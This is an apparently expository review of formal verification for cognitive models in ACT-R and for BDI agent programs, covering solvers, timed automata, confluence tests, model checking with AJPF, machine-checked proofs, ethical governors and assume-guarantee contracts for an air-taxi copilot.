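Now some rule must have been able to fire and must have produced the next state. But this version can never reveal a deadlock, because every effect sets the recording variable to a rule's number, never 0. It needs one more alternative, in which all preconditions are false and the variable is 0. Each effect must also specify that the slots a rule doesn't change keep their values. The paper's example lists only the slots that change, which would let the solver change the others arbitrarily and raise false alarms.

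The published results can't have come from the printed formula, since the solver proved that no deadlock was possible, so the program presumably used another one. Joining the implications with "and" instead of "or", for instance, gives correct answers as long as two rules never match in the same state. If two do match, the formula requires both to have fired, which is impossible, so the solver misses every run through that state.

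Readers can still retrace a reported defect by hand, but when the solver finds none, they have to trust a formula they haven't seen.

### What the solver found

Langenfeld and colleagues report that the cognitive model has no deadlock in its first six transitions, which are enough for it to attend to each of the two premises in turn, read it and store the result. This finding doesn't cover the later stage, when the model judges the conclusion. A separate 2019 analysis, described below, does cover that stage and also found no deadlock, which makes the uncertainty about the formula less worrying here.

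Sixteen formulas tested memory correctness, one for each combination of premises. Each would have a solution if some run stored anything other than the expected arrangement. Fifteen had no solution. The solution to the sixteenth exposed the copying error mentioned earlier, a wrong variable in the slot for position 2.

A tester could also have found this error by simulating all sixteen combinations and inspecting what each one stored, provided that each combination leads to only one run. The solver's advantage grows with the number of choices left open. Both methods require someone to write down the sixteen correct arrangements first, and a mistake there can hide a defect or cause a false alarm. Such mistakes are easy to make. The paper prints "*b* is to the right of *c*" next to an arrangement with *c* on the right, and one of its two sample rules puts *c* to the left of *b* after a premise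 that places *c* on the right.

### Recalling in time

The theory behind this cognitive model assumes that people finish arranging the objects before the conclusion appears on the screen. The rules must therefore recall the first arrangement and extend it within a fixed interval. Whether they can depends on activation, which Langenfeld and colleagues approximated by

*A*(*c*, *t*) = ln 2 − ln(1 − δ) − δ · (*t* − *t*c)

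where δ is the decay rate and *t*c the time at which chunk *c* first appeared. The solver found values of δ and the threshold that meet the deadline. When they set the initial activation too low, it proved that no values would do.

The linear approximation is rough, because ACT-R's usual simplified equation subtracts δ times the logarithm of the elapsed time, not δ times the elapsed time itself. With δ = 0.5 and ten seconds elapsed, the usual equation gives an activation of about 0.2, while the linear one gives −3.6. Recall is slower at low activation and fails below the threshold, so a check that uses the linear equation could wrongly reject a cognitive model that is fast enough.

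A pass means little if it depends on a psychologically implausible decay rate, but the modeller can exclude such values by adding limits on the settings to the formula. A failure is more useful, because if no acceptable settings meet the deadline, the modeller can discard the idea before writing the rest of the rules.

### Rules and chunks as communicating automata

The 2018 formulas covered selected rules and a simplified architecture. A year later, Langenfeld and colleagues translated whole cognitive models into timed automata. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks and a finite number of locations connected by edges. An edge can have a condition on the clocks, reset them, and send or receive a signal. A location can limit how long the automaton stays there. Several automata can run side by side as a network, where at each moment either time passes for all of them or some of them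 take an edge. Uppaal, an existing model-checking tool, can search all the combined states of the network.

In this translation, each production rule and each chunk becomes an automaton, and so does each module. The first recall in the addition task goes like this:

1. The automaton for the procedural module, which chooses the rules, waits for the firing time and then broadcasts a signal. Every rule automaton whose precondition holds marks itself as enabled.
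2. The procedural automaton picks one enabled rule, here the one that initialises the sum. That rule's automaton fills the goal slots and sends a request to the automaton for declarative memory.
3. The memory automaton passes the request to all the chunk automata at once. Those that match wait for the recall time, and then one of them writes its chunk into the retrieval buffer. If none matches, the memory automaton reports a failure after a time limit.
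4. The memory automaton signals that it has finished, and the procedural automaton begins the next cycle.

The choices among enabled rules in step 2 and matching chunks in step 3 are nondeterministic, so Uppaal tries every possibility. When it finds a defect, the modeller can replay the run that led to it in Uppaal's simulator, one edge at a time. The modeller has to fix the number of chunk automata in advance, but can add more and rerun the analysis if it detects that there are too few.

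### How the cost grows

Langenfeld and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to check, on an ordinary laptop, that every run of the addition rules ends with the correct sum. They varied the number of counting facts in memory. The second number of the sum was always 9 in one series and as large as the facts allowed in the other, where 1,000 facts meant counting 999 steps.

| Chunks in memory | Time, adding 9 | States, adding 9 | Time, adding the largest number | States, adding the largest number |
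|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09 s | 165 | 0.1 s | 681 |
| 100 | 0.29 s | 165 | 2.5 s | 2,931 |
| 500 | 1.20 s | 165 | 65.2 s | 14,931 |
| 1,000 | 2.70 s | 165 | 254.8 s | 29,931 |

With a fixed sum, the run doesn't get longer, so the number of states stays at 165. Time still grows roughly in proportion to the number of chunks, because the tool has to check at every step whether each chunk automaton matches.

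In the second series, both the number of states and the time per state grow. With *n* chunks there are exactly 30*n* − 69 states, so each further count adds 30 states. From 100 chunks upwards, handling one state takes about 8.5 microseconds per chunk. The total time is therefore about 8.5 microseconds × *n* × 30*n*, which grows with the square of *n*. For 1,000 chunks this gives 255 seconds, very close to the measured time.

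They also tested a version in which each counting fact is its own production rule. With 1,000 rules, the analysis took 11.9 seconds. Analysing the cognitive model of spatial reasoning, which has about 40 rules and fewer than ten learned chunks, took 146 milliseconds and involved 701 states. This analysis found no deadlock for any combination of two premises and a conclusion.

These figures are encouraging, but addition is a favourable case. Only one fact fits each request and, except in sums that start with 0, only one rule matches at a time, so there is essentially a single run. If ten successive requests each had two suitable answers, there could be 1,024 runs. Some would share states, but the computation needed could still grow far faster than quadratically. The spatial reasoning task branches mainly because the premises differ. The measurements don't show how the method performs on a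 cognitive model with many competing strategies or many similar memories.

Each measurement also covers a single sum. The search explores every choice that the architecture leaves open, but the modeller still chooses the inputs. To find the fault in 0 + 1, the modeller has to include a sum that begins with 0 or let the environment automaton supply all the sums.

Because the timed version assumes perfect memory, it also misses failures caused by forgetting. None of the addition rules responds to a failed recall, yet they pass the analysis with 1,000 chunks. Langenfeld and colleagues mention that the chunk automata could easily be changed to include occasional forgetting. Letting a matching chunk behave as if it didn't match would expose the deadlock after a failed recall, but wouldn't show how often it happens.

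### Does the order of the rules matter?

The checks so far need a description of the right result. *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) examines confluence, which can be checked without one. A cognitive model is confluent if the choice of rules does not affect the final result. More exactly, two states are joinable if some state can be reached from both, and a transition system is confluent if any two states reachable from the same state in any number of steps are joinable.

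Checking confluence directly would mean examining every pair of runs. Local confluence is easier to check because it concerns only single steps. Whenever two different steps are possible from a state, their results must be joinable. Gall and Frühwirth wrongly remark that confluence and local confluence are equivalent in all transition systems.

Suppose an agent wavers between two plans. While considering the lift, it can take the lift or switch to considering the ramp. While considering the ramp, it can take the ramp or switch back. This system is locally confluent because, whichever plan the agent is considering, its two possible steps can still lead to the same state. For example, an agent that switches from the lift to the ramp can switch back and take the lift. The system is not confluent, because the agent may finally take the lift or take the ramp, and no state can be reached from both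 of these.

The example works only because the agent can waver forever. If every run ends, local confluence implies confluence, by Newman's lemma. Gramlich notes in *Confluence without Termination via Parallel Critical Pairs* that without termination, one usually needs much stronger local conditions. Ivanov's *On Newman's Lemma and Non-termination* gives criteria for recognising when the two properties still coincide. The mistake doesn't undermine the test for ACT-R, because Gall and Frühwirth state their final theorem only for cognitive models that terminate. But the test can't be relied on for an agent designed to run indefinitely, such as a simulated air traffic controller.

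### Critical pairs

The test works on the translation into Constraint Handling Rules. It takes two rules, or two copies of the same rule, and constructs the smallest state in which both can fire, called an overlap. Applying each rule to the overlap gives two new states, called a critical pair. If every critical pair is joinable, the program is locally confluent. Checking the overlaps is enough because a rule that can fire in one state can also fire in any larger state that contains it, so each overlap represents all the larger states that contain it. A finite set of rules has finitely many overlaps, even if it has infinitely many states.

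Many overlaps make no sense in ACT-R, because the general method may combine two rules into a state with two goal buffers. Gall and Frühwirth exclude these with an invariant that holds exactly for the translations of genuine ACT-R states. It has five parts:

- There is exactly one store of chunks.
- Every buffer has exactly one entry, which refers to a chunk in the store.
- No two chunks share an identifier.
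- No slot has two values.
- The state contains only the kinds of constraint that the architecture allows, and all its values are known.

For some invariants, adding constraints can repair a bad overlap, and the test then has to check the repaired versions, which may be infinitely many. Here, no addition can remove a second goal buffer, so the test can discard an overlap that has one. Overlaps contain variables because each stands for many states, so applying the fifth part strictly would discard all of them and every program would pass. The test makes sense only if the invariant applies to the states produced by filling in the variables, which is how the worked example treats it.

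That example is a single rule for counting. If the goal chunk contains a number and memory has delivered the fact about its successor, the rule writes the successor into the goal and requests the next fact. The rule can overlap only with itself. Once the impossible overlaps are excluded, one remains, in which both copies of the rule act on the same goal and the same fact. Each number has one successor, so both copies produce the same result and the rule is confluent.

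If a child has not yet learned a stable order and sometimes thinks that 5 follows 3, the same memory request could return two different answers. The test would then fail and display the smallest state that shows why. Gall and Frühwirth say that the example clearly terminates if memory is finite. Memory must also contain no loop, because the same rule would never stop if it stepped through the days of the week.

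Applying the idea by hand to the addition rules reveals more than the search of 0 + 1 did. Raising the total and raising the count can both be possible only if *total* and *counted* contain the same number, say *k*. Whichever goes up first, the next recall raises the other and both slots then contain *k* + 1, so the two branches meet again unless *k* + 1 is the target. In that case, the branch that raises the count first stops early and answers *k*. The slots can be equal only if the sum began with 0, so the rules may get 0 + *n* wrong for every *n* from 1 upwards. One critical pair covers all these sums, whereas a bounded search would have to examine them one by one.

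The published test would be too strict even for the branches that meet. Gall and Frühwirth point out that two runs may give the same chunk different identifiers, and their states then don't count as equal. The two branches also leave different outdated goal chunks in the store, one with the higher total and one with the higher count. A more useful test would treat states as equivalent if they differ only in these ways. *On Proving Confluence Modulo Equivalence for Constraint Handling Rules* (2016) provides the theory for this and divides a proof into finitely many cases, again with a guarantee for terminating programs. *Confluence Modulo Equivalence with Invariants in Constraint Handling Rules* (2018) adds invariants to this approach.

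### When different outcomes are intended

A failed confluence test may not indicate a defect, because psychologists often write competing rules on purpose to represent the different strategies people use. A child may add 3 and 2 by counting or by remembering the answer, and may remember it wrongly. In a recognition memory model, a simulated participant who guesses must be able to say either "old" or "new". Making such a model confluent would remove the behaviour it is meant to explain.

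The useful output is therefore the list of pairs that fail to join. The modeller can review it to separate deliberate competition from accidental interference. Some entries will be irrelevant, since the test considers every valid ACT-R state, including states that no run reaches. For example, the pair in the addition rules would appear even if the experiment never used a sum that starts with 0. The modeller also needs to check the answers separately, because a cognitive model that answers 7 to every sum passes the confluence test.

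### Checking rules without running them

All three analyses require a formal account of how ACT-R behaves. In *Scaper*, Chona and Ritter (2025) take a simpler approach that software developers have used since the 1970s. Their tool searches the text of a cognitive model for suspicious inconsistencies, without working out how the model would run. It lists where the rules use each type of chunk and checks whether the slots named there belong to that type. If a rule names a *sucessor* slot and the type defines *successor*, the tool reports a mismatch.

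They tried it on published ACT-R code. The tool completed its analysis of 26 files, containing 1,212 production rules, in about five seconds. It could not fully analyse another 129 files, because these were written for older versions of ACT-R or contained only auxiliary functions. In the 26 files it found:

- 6 chunk types that nothing uses
- 270 uses of a slot that the chunk's type does not define
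- 382 chunks in rules with no slots filled in
- 923 uses of slots in chunks whose type is not defined at all

Most of these oddities may not be errors. Recent versions of ACT-R let programmers omit type definitions, and some oddities may be left over from debugging. Chona and Ritter did not examine whether any of them changes a cognitive model's predictions. The tool also gives each file a score out of 100, deducting 5, 10 or 50 points depending on the kind of issue. The median score for the design of the rules was 91.6%. Chona and Ritter chose these penalties themselves, so the scores indicate tidiness more than correctness.

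The main advantage of this approach is that it works on files psychologists already have. The 2019 analysis with timed automata required translating the rules by hand, and it covered two tasks. Scaper processed 26 cognitive models in the time it takes to open one. But it would have missed the copying error in the spatial reasoning task, because the wrong variable was legal there, and it would find nothing wrong with the addition rules.

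## Checking programs written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans

To check an ACT-R model, a psychologist has to know what its slots and buffers stand for. Programs in BDI languages need less interpretation because the programmer has already written the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as separate data. As in Bordini and Moreira's definitions for AgentSpeak(L), a checking tool can use this data to determine whether a delivery robot believes the lift is blocked or intends to use it.

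The interpreter that runs such programs also has an operational semantics. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, give this as a typical rule:

⟨*BB*, +*b* : *I*, *S*⟩ → ⟨*BB* ∪ {*b*}, *I*, *S*′⟩

*BB* is the belief base, *I* is the stack of things the agent still has to do, and *S* is the current stage of the interpreter's cycle. If the top item of *I* is an instruction to add the belief *b*, the interpreter adds *b* to *BB*, removes the instruction and moves to the next stage. A few dozen such rules define a transition system for every program in the language.

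### The reasoning cycle

AgentSpeak, the most widely used of these languages, has plans of the form

+!*goal* : *guard* ← *step*; *step*; …

The agent considers the plan when it adopts the goal, and may choose it only if the guard, usually a condition on the agent's beliefs, is true. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) divides the interpreter's cycle into three phases. In the sensing phase, the agent collects percepts and messages, updates its beliefs and queues an event for each change. In the deliberation phase, it takes one event from the queue, chooses a plan for it, attaches the plan to a new or existing intention, and selects one intention to advance. In the acting phase, it carries out one step of that intention. The step may create further events, such as a new sub-goal, which wait for a later cycle.

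Gwendolen, the language used in much of the verification work described below, has plans of the same form. Its achievement goals persist, so the agent keeps trying plans for such a goal until it believes the goal is true. An agent in GOAL, a third language, has a belief base, a goal base and a set of actions with conditions. It repeatedly performs some action whose condition is true.

### A robot that should not drive into things

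Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel along a corridor, and in any cycle its sensor may report the path as clear or blocked. Its program has two plans:

+!deliver : not blocked ← !move

+!move : true ← release_brake; drive

With the upper plan, the robot adopts the goal of moving if it doesn't believe the path is blocked. With the lower one, it releases the brake and, one cycle later, drives. A goal with no suitable plan waits for the next cycle. The robot must never intend to move while it believes the path is blocked, where intending to move means having that goal and a chosen plan for it. These are the states at the end of each cycle:

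| State | Believes the path is blocked | Still to do | Next if the sensor reports "clear" | Next if it reports "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | deliver (no plan yet) | Ready | Waiting |
| Waiting | yes | deliver (no plan yet) | Ready | Waiting |
| Ready | no | move (no plan yet) | Rolling | Fault |
| Rolling | no | drive | Finished | Finished |
| Fault | yes | drive | Finished | Finished |

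A search reaches the fault after two cycles. The robot finds the path clear and adopts the goal of moving, and then the obstacle appears. The plan for moving has no guard, so the robot chooses it anyway.

If that plan is also given the guard "not blocked", a robot in the Ready state that senses an obstacle waits, the search no longer reaches the Fault state, and every remaining row satisfies the requirement. The robot can still drive into an obstacle, though, because a BDI agent commits to all the steps of a plan once it has chosen it, even if the plan stops being relevant (Léveillé, 2025, *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*). If the sensor reports an obstacle to a robot in the Rolling state, the robot updates its belief and then drives within the same cycle. The plan is finished by the end of the cycle, so the table shows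 no intention to move.

A better repair is to release the brake in the plan for delivering, so that driving is the only step in the plan for moving. The robot then checks the guard and drives in the same cycle, using the same sensor reading.

### Running every version of the program

Dennis, Fisher and others check real programs with a framework called MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages). Its Agent Infrastructure Layer is a toolkit of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans, intentions and the usual semantic rules. A developer builds an interpreter for a BDI language by arranging these rules into that language's reasoning cycle. Bordini and colleagues report interpreters for GOAL and a smaller language, SAAPL. Agents written in different languages can run in one system.

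The other part, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), is the model checker. It extends Java PathFinder, a version of the Java virtual machine that records each point where an execution could have gone differently, returns to it and tries the alternative. AJPF therefore runs the agent's program itself, whereas Langenfeld and colleagues had to translate their ACT-R rules into timed automata by hand. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, consider this the main benefit for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, because the tool checks the code that will make the decisions in operation. But the result applies to a program deployed on a different interpreter only if the two interpreters behave alike.

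Users state properties in temporal logic with five extra operators. B means that the agent has a given belief, and I that it has a goal and a chosen plan for it. The other three cover goals with or without a plan, the last action that changed the environment, and facts that the agent could perceive there. The requirement on the delivery robot becomes

always ¬(I move ∧ B blocked)

The operators can't be nested, so they can't express what one robot believes another believes. To check a property, AJPF builds a small automaton that recognises violations and runs it alongside the program.

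Bordini and colleagues tested the benefit of the agent-specific version on a program in which one agent has to pick up an object. They checked the property that the agent eventually picks it up.

| | Java PathFinder | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | 11,080 | 11 |
| Time | 7 min 3 s | 4 s |
| Memory | 59 MB | 26 MB |

Much of the saving comes from recording a state only at the end of a reasoning cycle. Bordini and colleagues therefore warn users to avoid properties that depend on what happens within a cycle. For example, the half-repaired delivery robot believes the path is blocked while still intending to move, but only in the middle of a cycle, so AJPF would miss the conflict and pass the robot.

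The tool also needs a substitute for the outside world. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) identify every percept the program can receive, and the model checker tries all combinations of them each time the agent reads its percepts. The result holds however the world behaves, even if the sensors are wrong, and doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulated environment. But ten independent yes-or-no percepts give 1,024 combinations in every cycle. Some combinations may also be impossible in reality, and an error that occurs only in one of those is a false alarm.

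### Correct decisions and correct outcomes

Dennis and colleagues try this on a robot that searches a collapsed building for a survivor. The building is a grid of nine squares, and in each square the robot either sees a human or doesn't. AJPF verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square. (The paper's written-out version of this second property has a misplaced bracket. It requires a full tour from any moment at which the robot doesn't see a human, and a robot that finds somebody in the second square would violate it.)

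Both properties concern beliefs. To conclude that the robot really finds the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays put.

An automatic theorem prover used these assumptions and the verified property about visiting every square to prove that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails without the last assumption, because a human who walks around may never be in the same square as the robot.

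The assumption about position matters because the robot's plan for moving on adds the belief that the robot is in the next square before it sends the command to the motors. If the wheels are stuck, the robot will stay in the first square but come to believe that it has toured the whole building, and the verified property will still be true.

AJPF thus establishes that the program makes the right decisions given its beliefs, whatever percepts arrive. It doesn't establish that the beliefs are true or that the actions work. Dennis and colleagues make the same point in general terms: instead of checking that nothing bad ever happens, one checks that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens. (They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That is a weaker condition, since an agent with no opinion on the matter satisfies it.)

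Whether the beliefs are true depends on other parts of the system. In Dennis and colleagues' satellite controller, a separate component converts measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into statements such as "a thruster is broken". In Luckcuck and colleagues' proposed inspection rover, neural networks are allowed to classify images but not to make the main decisions. If a network mistakes a waste drum for a shadow, the verified agent may drive into the drum, even though its decision was correct given its beliefs.

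This division of labour is sensible where the agent replaces a human operator, since people judge an operator's decisions by the information available at the time. It also makes teams easier to check. The search robot has a partner that lifts rubble, and Dennis and colleagues checked the two separately. The searcher always reports any human it finds, and the lifter, once it receives a report, eventually believes the human is free. So if messages always arrive, whenever the searcher finds a human, the lifter eventually believes that human is free. In a more realistic version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. That may never happen, so they could verify only that the lifter eventually intends to free the human or believes it has done so.

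### Ethical choices

The same approach works for ethical rules that can be written down. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, use a governor, a component that assesses a robot's options and keeps only the most ethical. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how they and others checked such a governor in a setting where a person may walk towards a dangerous object. The robot's planner proposes points where the robot could step in, and the governor ranks them by Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and self-protection third. They chose these laws as a test case despite the laws' well-known flaws.

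For the check, an artificial environment replaced the planner and the simulator that predicts what each option would lead to. For every pair of options, it indicated which, if either, was better under a given law. With three options, this gives 27 combinations per law, of which only 13 are consistent rankings. Some of the others are circular, with each option better than the next. Checking these impossible cases takes extra time but doesn't weaken a positive result. AJPF verified, for example, that if the governor selects an option that breaks the third law, every alternative breaks the first or the second.

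This shows that the governor implements the ranking, but not that the ranking is good. Dennis and Fisher argue against relying on the approval of the people affected to settle that question. They give an example from their own work in which a smart home has to respond to a fire at night. The home follows the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Having the lights on counts as −1 because it uses electricity, and having the people safe counts as +10. The intended response was to switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave.

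The home refused to switch on the lights because the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In the dark, people can leave only if the lights are on, so having the lights on (valued at −1) was a means to their leaving (+10). The plan also broke the rule against intending anything bad, because the lights being on was listed as an intended result of switching them on. The designers couldn't agree on a remedy, but they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of having the lights on, so that it would no longer be a means to anything.

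Most people would have approved each rule and number in this example, because the fault appears only when one works out what they imply together. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking situations where the right answer is clear. For example, they would check that the home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night. They place the uncrewed aircraft in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) in this category. That paper ranks ethical principles by how wrong it is to violate them. Checking clear cases can't help with dilemmas on which people disagree.

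### How many runs a tester would have to try

If an agent has two independent intentions with ten steps each, it can interleave them in any order. A run is fixed by which 10 of the 20 steps belong to the first intention, so there are

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

possible runs. A model checker has much less to do, because the order in which the agent reached a state often makes no difference. If only the progress of each intention matters, there are 11 × 11 = 121 states. The number grows if the steps affect each other or the agent remembers the order in which it did things.

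In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014), the number of possible runs is large even without interleaving, mainly because of how BDI agents handle failure. When a plan fails, most BDI interpreters try another plan for the same goal, and give up only when none is left. Suppose the delivery robot can take the lift or the ramp, each plan has a single action, and either action may fail. Without second attempts there are four possible runs, because the robot can succeed or fail on either route. With second attempts there are six, because each failure leads the robot to try the other route, which may also succeed or fail.

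The effect multiplies when plans have sub-goals with several plans of their own. Winikoff and Cranefield derived formulas for regular trees of goals and plans, and also counted the runs of a business application at the car manufacturer Daimler:

| Program | Successful runs without second attempts | Successful runs with second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 goals, 2 plans each | 128 | about 6.3 × 10¹² |
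| 91 goals, 3 plans each | 1,594,323 | about 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Daimler application, 57 goals | 294,912 | about 10¹² to 3 × 10²⁰ |

The range for Daimler comes from assuming either one action or four in each plan at the bottom of the tree. All the figures leave out unsuccessful runs, which are at least as common as successful ones in most of these cases.

Unsuccessful runs are also hard to produce in a test because second attempts make the agent robust. In a three-level tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and a 5% chance of each action failing, the top goal fails in 72% of runs without second attempts but in only 0.81% with them. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing cannot give assurance about a whole BDI system.

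This conclusion assumes a demanding standard, that the tests must cover every path through the program. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that an ordinary program with 62 statements, the same as the number of actions in the 21-goal agent, has at most about 7 × 10⁹ paths, and usually far fewer. But an ordinary program with 363 statements can have 5 × 10⁵⁷ paths, and developers routinely test programs of that size without covering every path. If the tests only have to make every action succeed once and fail once, 124 tests are enough for the 21-goal agent.

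Winikoff and Cranefield chose the stricter standard because a BDI agent's behaviour depends on its history. A plan may work at the start of a mission and fail after another plan has used up the battery. That is a good reason to distrust a suite of 124 tests, but some of the 10¹² runs may not differ in ways that matter. Many of the runs also involve implausibly many failures. Allowing at most a tenth of the actions in a run to fail reduces the number of successful runs for the 91-goal tree from 10¹⁰⁷ to about 10⁴⁸, which is still far too many to test.

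### Testing in simulation

Developers who want to test BDI agents in simulation often have to write a second version of the program for the simulator, and the two versions drift apart. To make each test more informative, Baiardi and colleagues connected JaKtA, a BDI framework, to Alchemist, a general-purpose simulator, so that the same program can run inside and outside the simulator. Alchemist is a discrete event simulator, which keeps a schedule of events and moves its clock from one to the next. A developer can therefore repeat a run exactly, which is rarely possible with real robots.

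The developer has to decide how much of the reasoning cycle counts as one event. Suppose two robots want to enter a lift that has room for one. If a whole cycle is one event, one robot senses that the lift is free and enters before the other senses anything, so they never collide. If sensing and acting are separate events, both may sense that the lift is free and then drive in. Baiardi and colleagues tested different choices on a group of simulated drones and found that the wrong one can give misleading results.

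Exhaustive checking doesn't remove this problem. As Bordini and colleagues describe it, AJPF also runs a full cycle of one agent before turning to the next, so it would probably miss the collision too. Simulation has the advantage of covering outcomes as well as decisions, such as whether the lift has room. But it covers only the runs that someone simulates in a modelled world. It seems best suited to checking whether a proof's assumptions are plausible, such as whether survivors stay put.

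### Proof by machine

A proof can replace the search through states. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, to formalise an existing method for reasoning about GOAL programs. The agent's state is a list of beliefs and a list of goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and each goal must be achievable and not something the agent already believes is true.

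The main results reduce statements about infinite runs to statements about single actions. Let "φ unless ψ" mean that once φ is true, it stays true until ψ becomes true, if that ever happens. Jensen proved that this holds in every run exactly when each of the agent's actions satisfies

{φ ∧ ¬ψ} action {φ ∨ ψ}

For each action, one checks that if φ is true and ψ is false beforehand, at least one of them is true afterwards. An agent with five actions needs five such checks, however long it runs. Proving that ψ eventually becomes true also requires finding an action that always makes ψ true when φ is true and ψ is false. This proof relies on fairness, the assumption that every action keeps getting a turn.

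Jensen's example is an agent that goes to a room, approaches a block, picks it up, returns and puts it down. The proof has a part for each step and concludes that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. The general framework took about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100, which Isabelle checks in about a minute. Much of the work went into showing that the descriptions of the actions don't contradict each other.

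1,100 lines is a lot for a program in which only one action makes sense at any moment, and Jensen calls such proofs tedious. The framework covers only single agents, and assumes that only the agent's own actions change its beliefs and that each action has a fixed result. The agent therefore can't discover that somebody has taken the block, whereas AJPF tests surprises of this sort in every cycle. The proof is about a simplified description of the program, and no machine-checked translation links that description to the program itself.

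AJPF checked the search robot on nine squares, and a larger building would need another run. A proof about the robot would also have to name the squares one by one, because Jensen's agents reason in propositional logic, which cannot express "every square". A logic with variables would remove this limit and should make proofs more general than AJPF's checks, though Isabelle would then probably need even more help from the user.

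## Verifying an agent that works with a person

To prove that their search robot finds a survivor, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the survivor does not move. When an agent and a person share a task, the proof needs assumptions about much more complicated behaviour, because the person reads messages, makes decisions and gives orders. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that failures in such systems are hard to anticipate because the parts can interact in unexpected ways.

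In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) followed one such system from its requirements to a checked agent. The agent is a copilot for an air taxi, written in Soar. The air taxi is a simulated AW609, an aircraft that takes off vertically and then tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane.

The copilot prepares takeoffs and landings and helps in two emergencies. In one, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot detects that GPS disagrees with the other two position sensors and tells the pilot, who accepts or rejects this assessment. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, the copilot recommends another site, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

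Bhattacharyya and colleagues based the division of labour on Crew Resource Management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. The copilot waits for an acknowledgement after passing on information, and the pilot has the final say in every decision. They therefore required that the active sensor not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

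An assume-guarantee contract is a component's promise about its outputs, conditional on stated assumptions about its inputs. A lift, for example, might guarantee that its doors stay open for ten seconds, assuming that nobody presses the "close" button. Nuzzo (2024), in *Stochastic Contracts for Requirement Analysis and Computer-Aided Construction of Assurance Cases*, writes a contract as a triple (*V*, *A*, *G*). *V* is the set of input and output variables. *A* contains the behaviours, or sequences of values of these variables, that satisfy the assumptions, and *G* contains those that satisfy the guarantees. A component with the behaviours *M* satisfies the contract if

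*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

Every behaviour of the component that meets the assumptions must also meet the guarantees. A lift whose doors shut as soon as somebody presses the button still satisfies its contract. The component's surroundings satisfy the contract if all their behaviours lie in *A*.

Two components together have a contract too. Its guarantee *G* contains the behaviours that satisfy both components' guarantees, and its assumption is

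*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬*G*

The outside world must meet both components' assumptions, except where the components' own guarantees already take care of them. If a delivery robot guarantees that it never presses "close", nobody else has to prevent the robot from doing so. (The formula presupposes that each component's guarantee set also includes every behaviour that violates its assumptions.)

An analyst can then prove a property of the whole system from the contracts and check each component separately against its own contract. This avoids searching all combinations of the components' states. Engineers can also replace a component without repeating the proof for the system, as long as the new one satisfies the old contract. But a contract may guarantee less than its component does, so the proof can fail even when the system has the property.

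Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the air taxi in AADL, a standard language for the architecture of embedded systems. They treated the pilot, the copilot and the three position sensors as separate components, each with its own requirements. The sensors are GPS, a laser rangefinder (lidar) and an inertial unit, which works out the position from the aircraft's accelerations. The AGREE tool attaches contracts to such a description and passes the proof to a model checker. It can also check whether a component's requirements contradict each other.

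The contracts printed in the paper contain guarantees but no separate assumptions. The pilot's contract guarantees that the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor if and only if the copilot reported that sensor as unreliable one step earlier. The delay prevents a circular argument in which the pilot's answer and the copilot's report depend on each other at the same moment.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because engineers cannot program a pilot. They can, however, test in a simulator whether pilots follow the contract, and the display can enforce parts of it. For example, the display could grey out the option to abort a landing except during the landing phase.

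### What the architecture proves

The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if the position it reports lies within set horizontal and vertical distances of the position reported by at least one other sensor. The copilot can never treat exactly one sensor as reliable, because if GPS is close to lidar, lidar is also close to GPS. AGREE proved this for each of the three sensors. However, if two sensors share the same error, the copilot trusts them and rejects the correct one.

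The copilot's guarantee about the active sensor has two cases:

- If the copilot recommended a sensor one step ago, and the pilot now agrees that the sensor active at that time is unreliable, the recommended sensor becomes active.
- Otherwise the active sensor stays the same.

The requirement follows because disagreement falls under the "otherwise" case, in which the sensor stays the same. This argument assumes nothing about how the pilot behaves, so it holds even if the pilot answers late or not at all.

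AGREE also proved a property that does depend on the pilot. The property is that whenever an unreliable sensor is active, at least one of three conditions holds: the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor became unreliable only in this step, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. If the pilot is busy and doesn't answer, the copilot keeps using the faulty GPS even though lidar works, and the property fails because none of the three conditions holds. The proof therefore relies on the pilot's guarantee to answer every report within one step and on the copilot recommending only reliable sensors.

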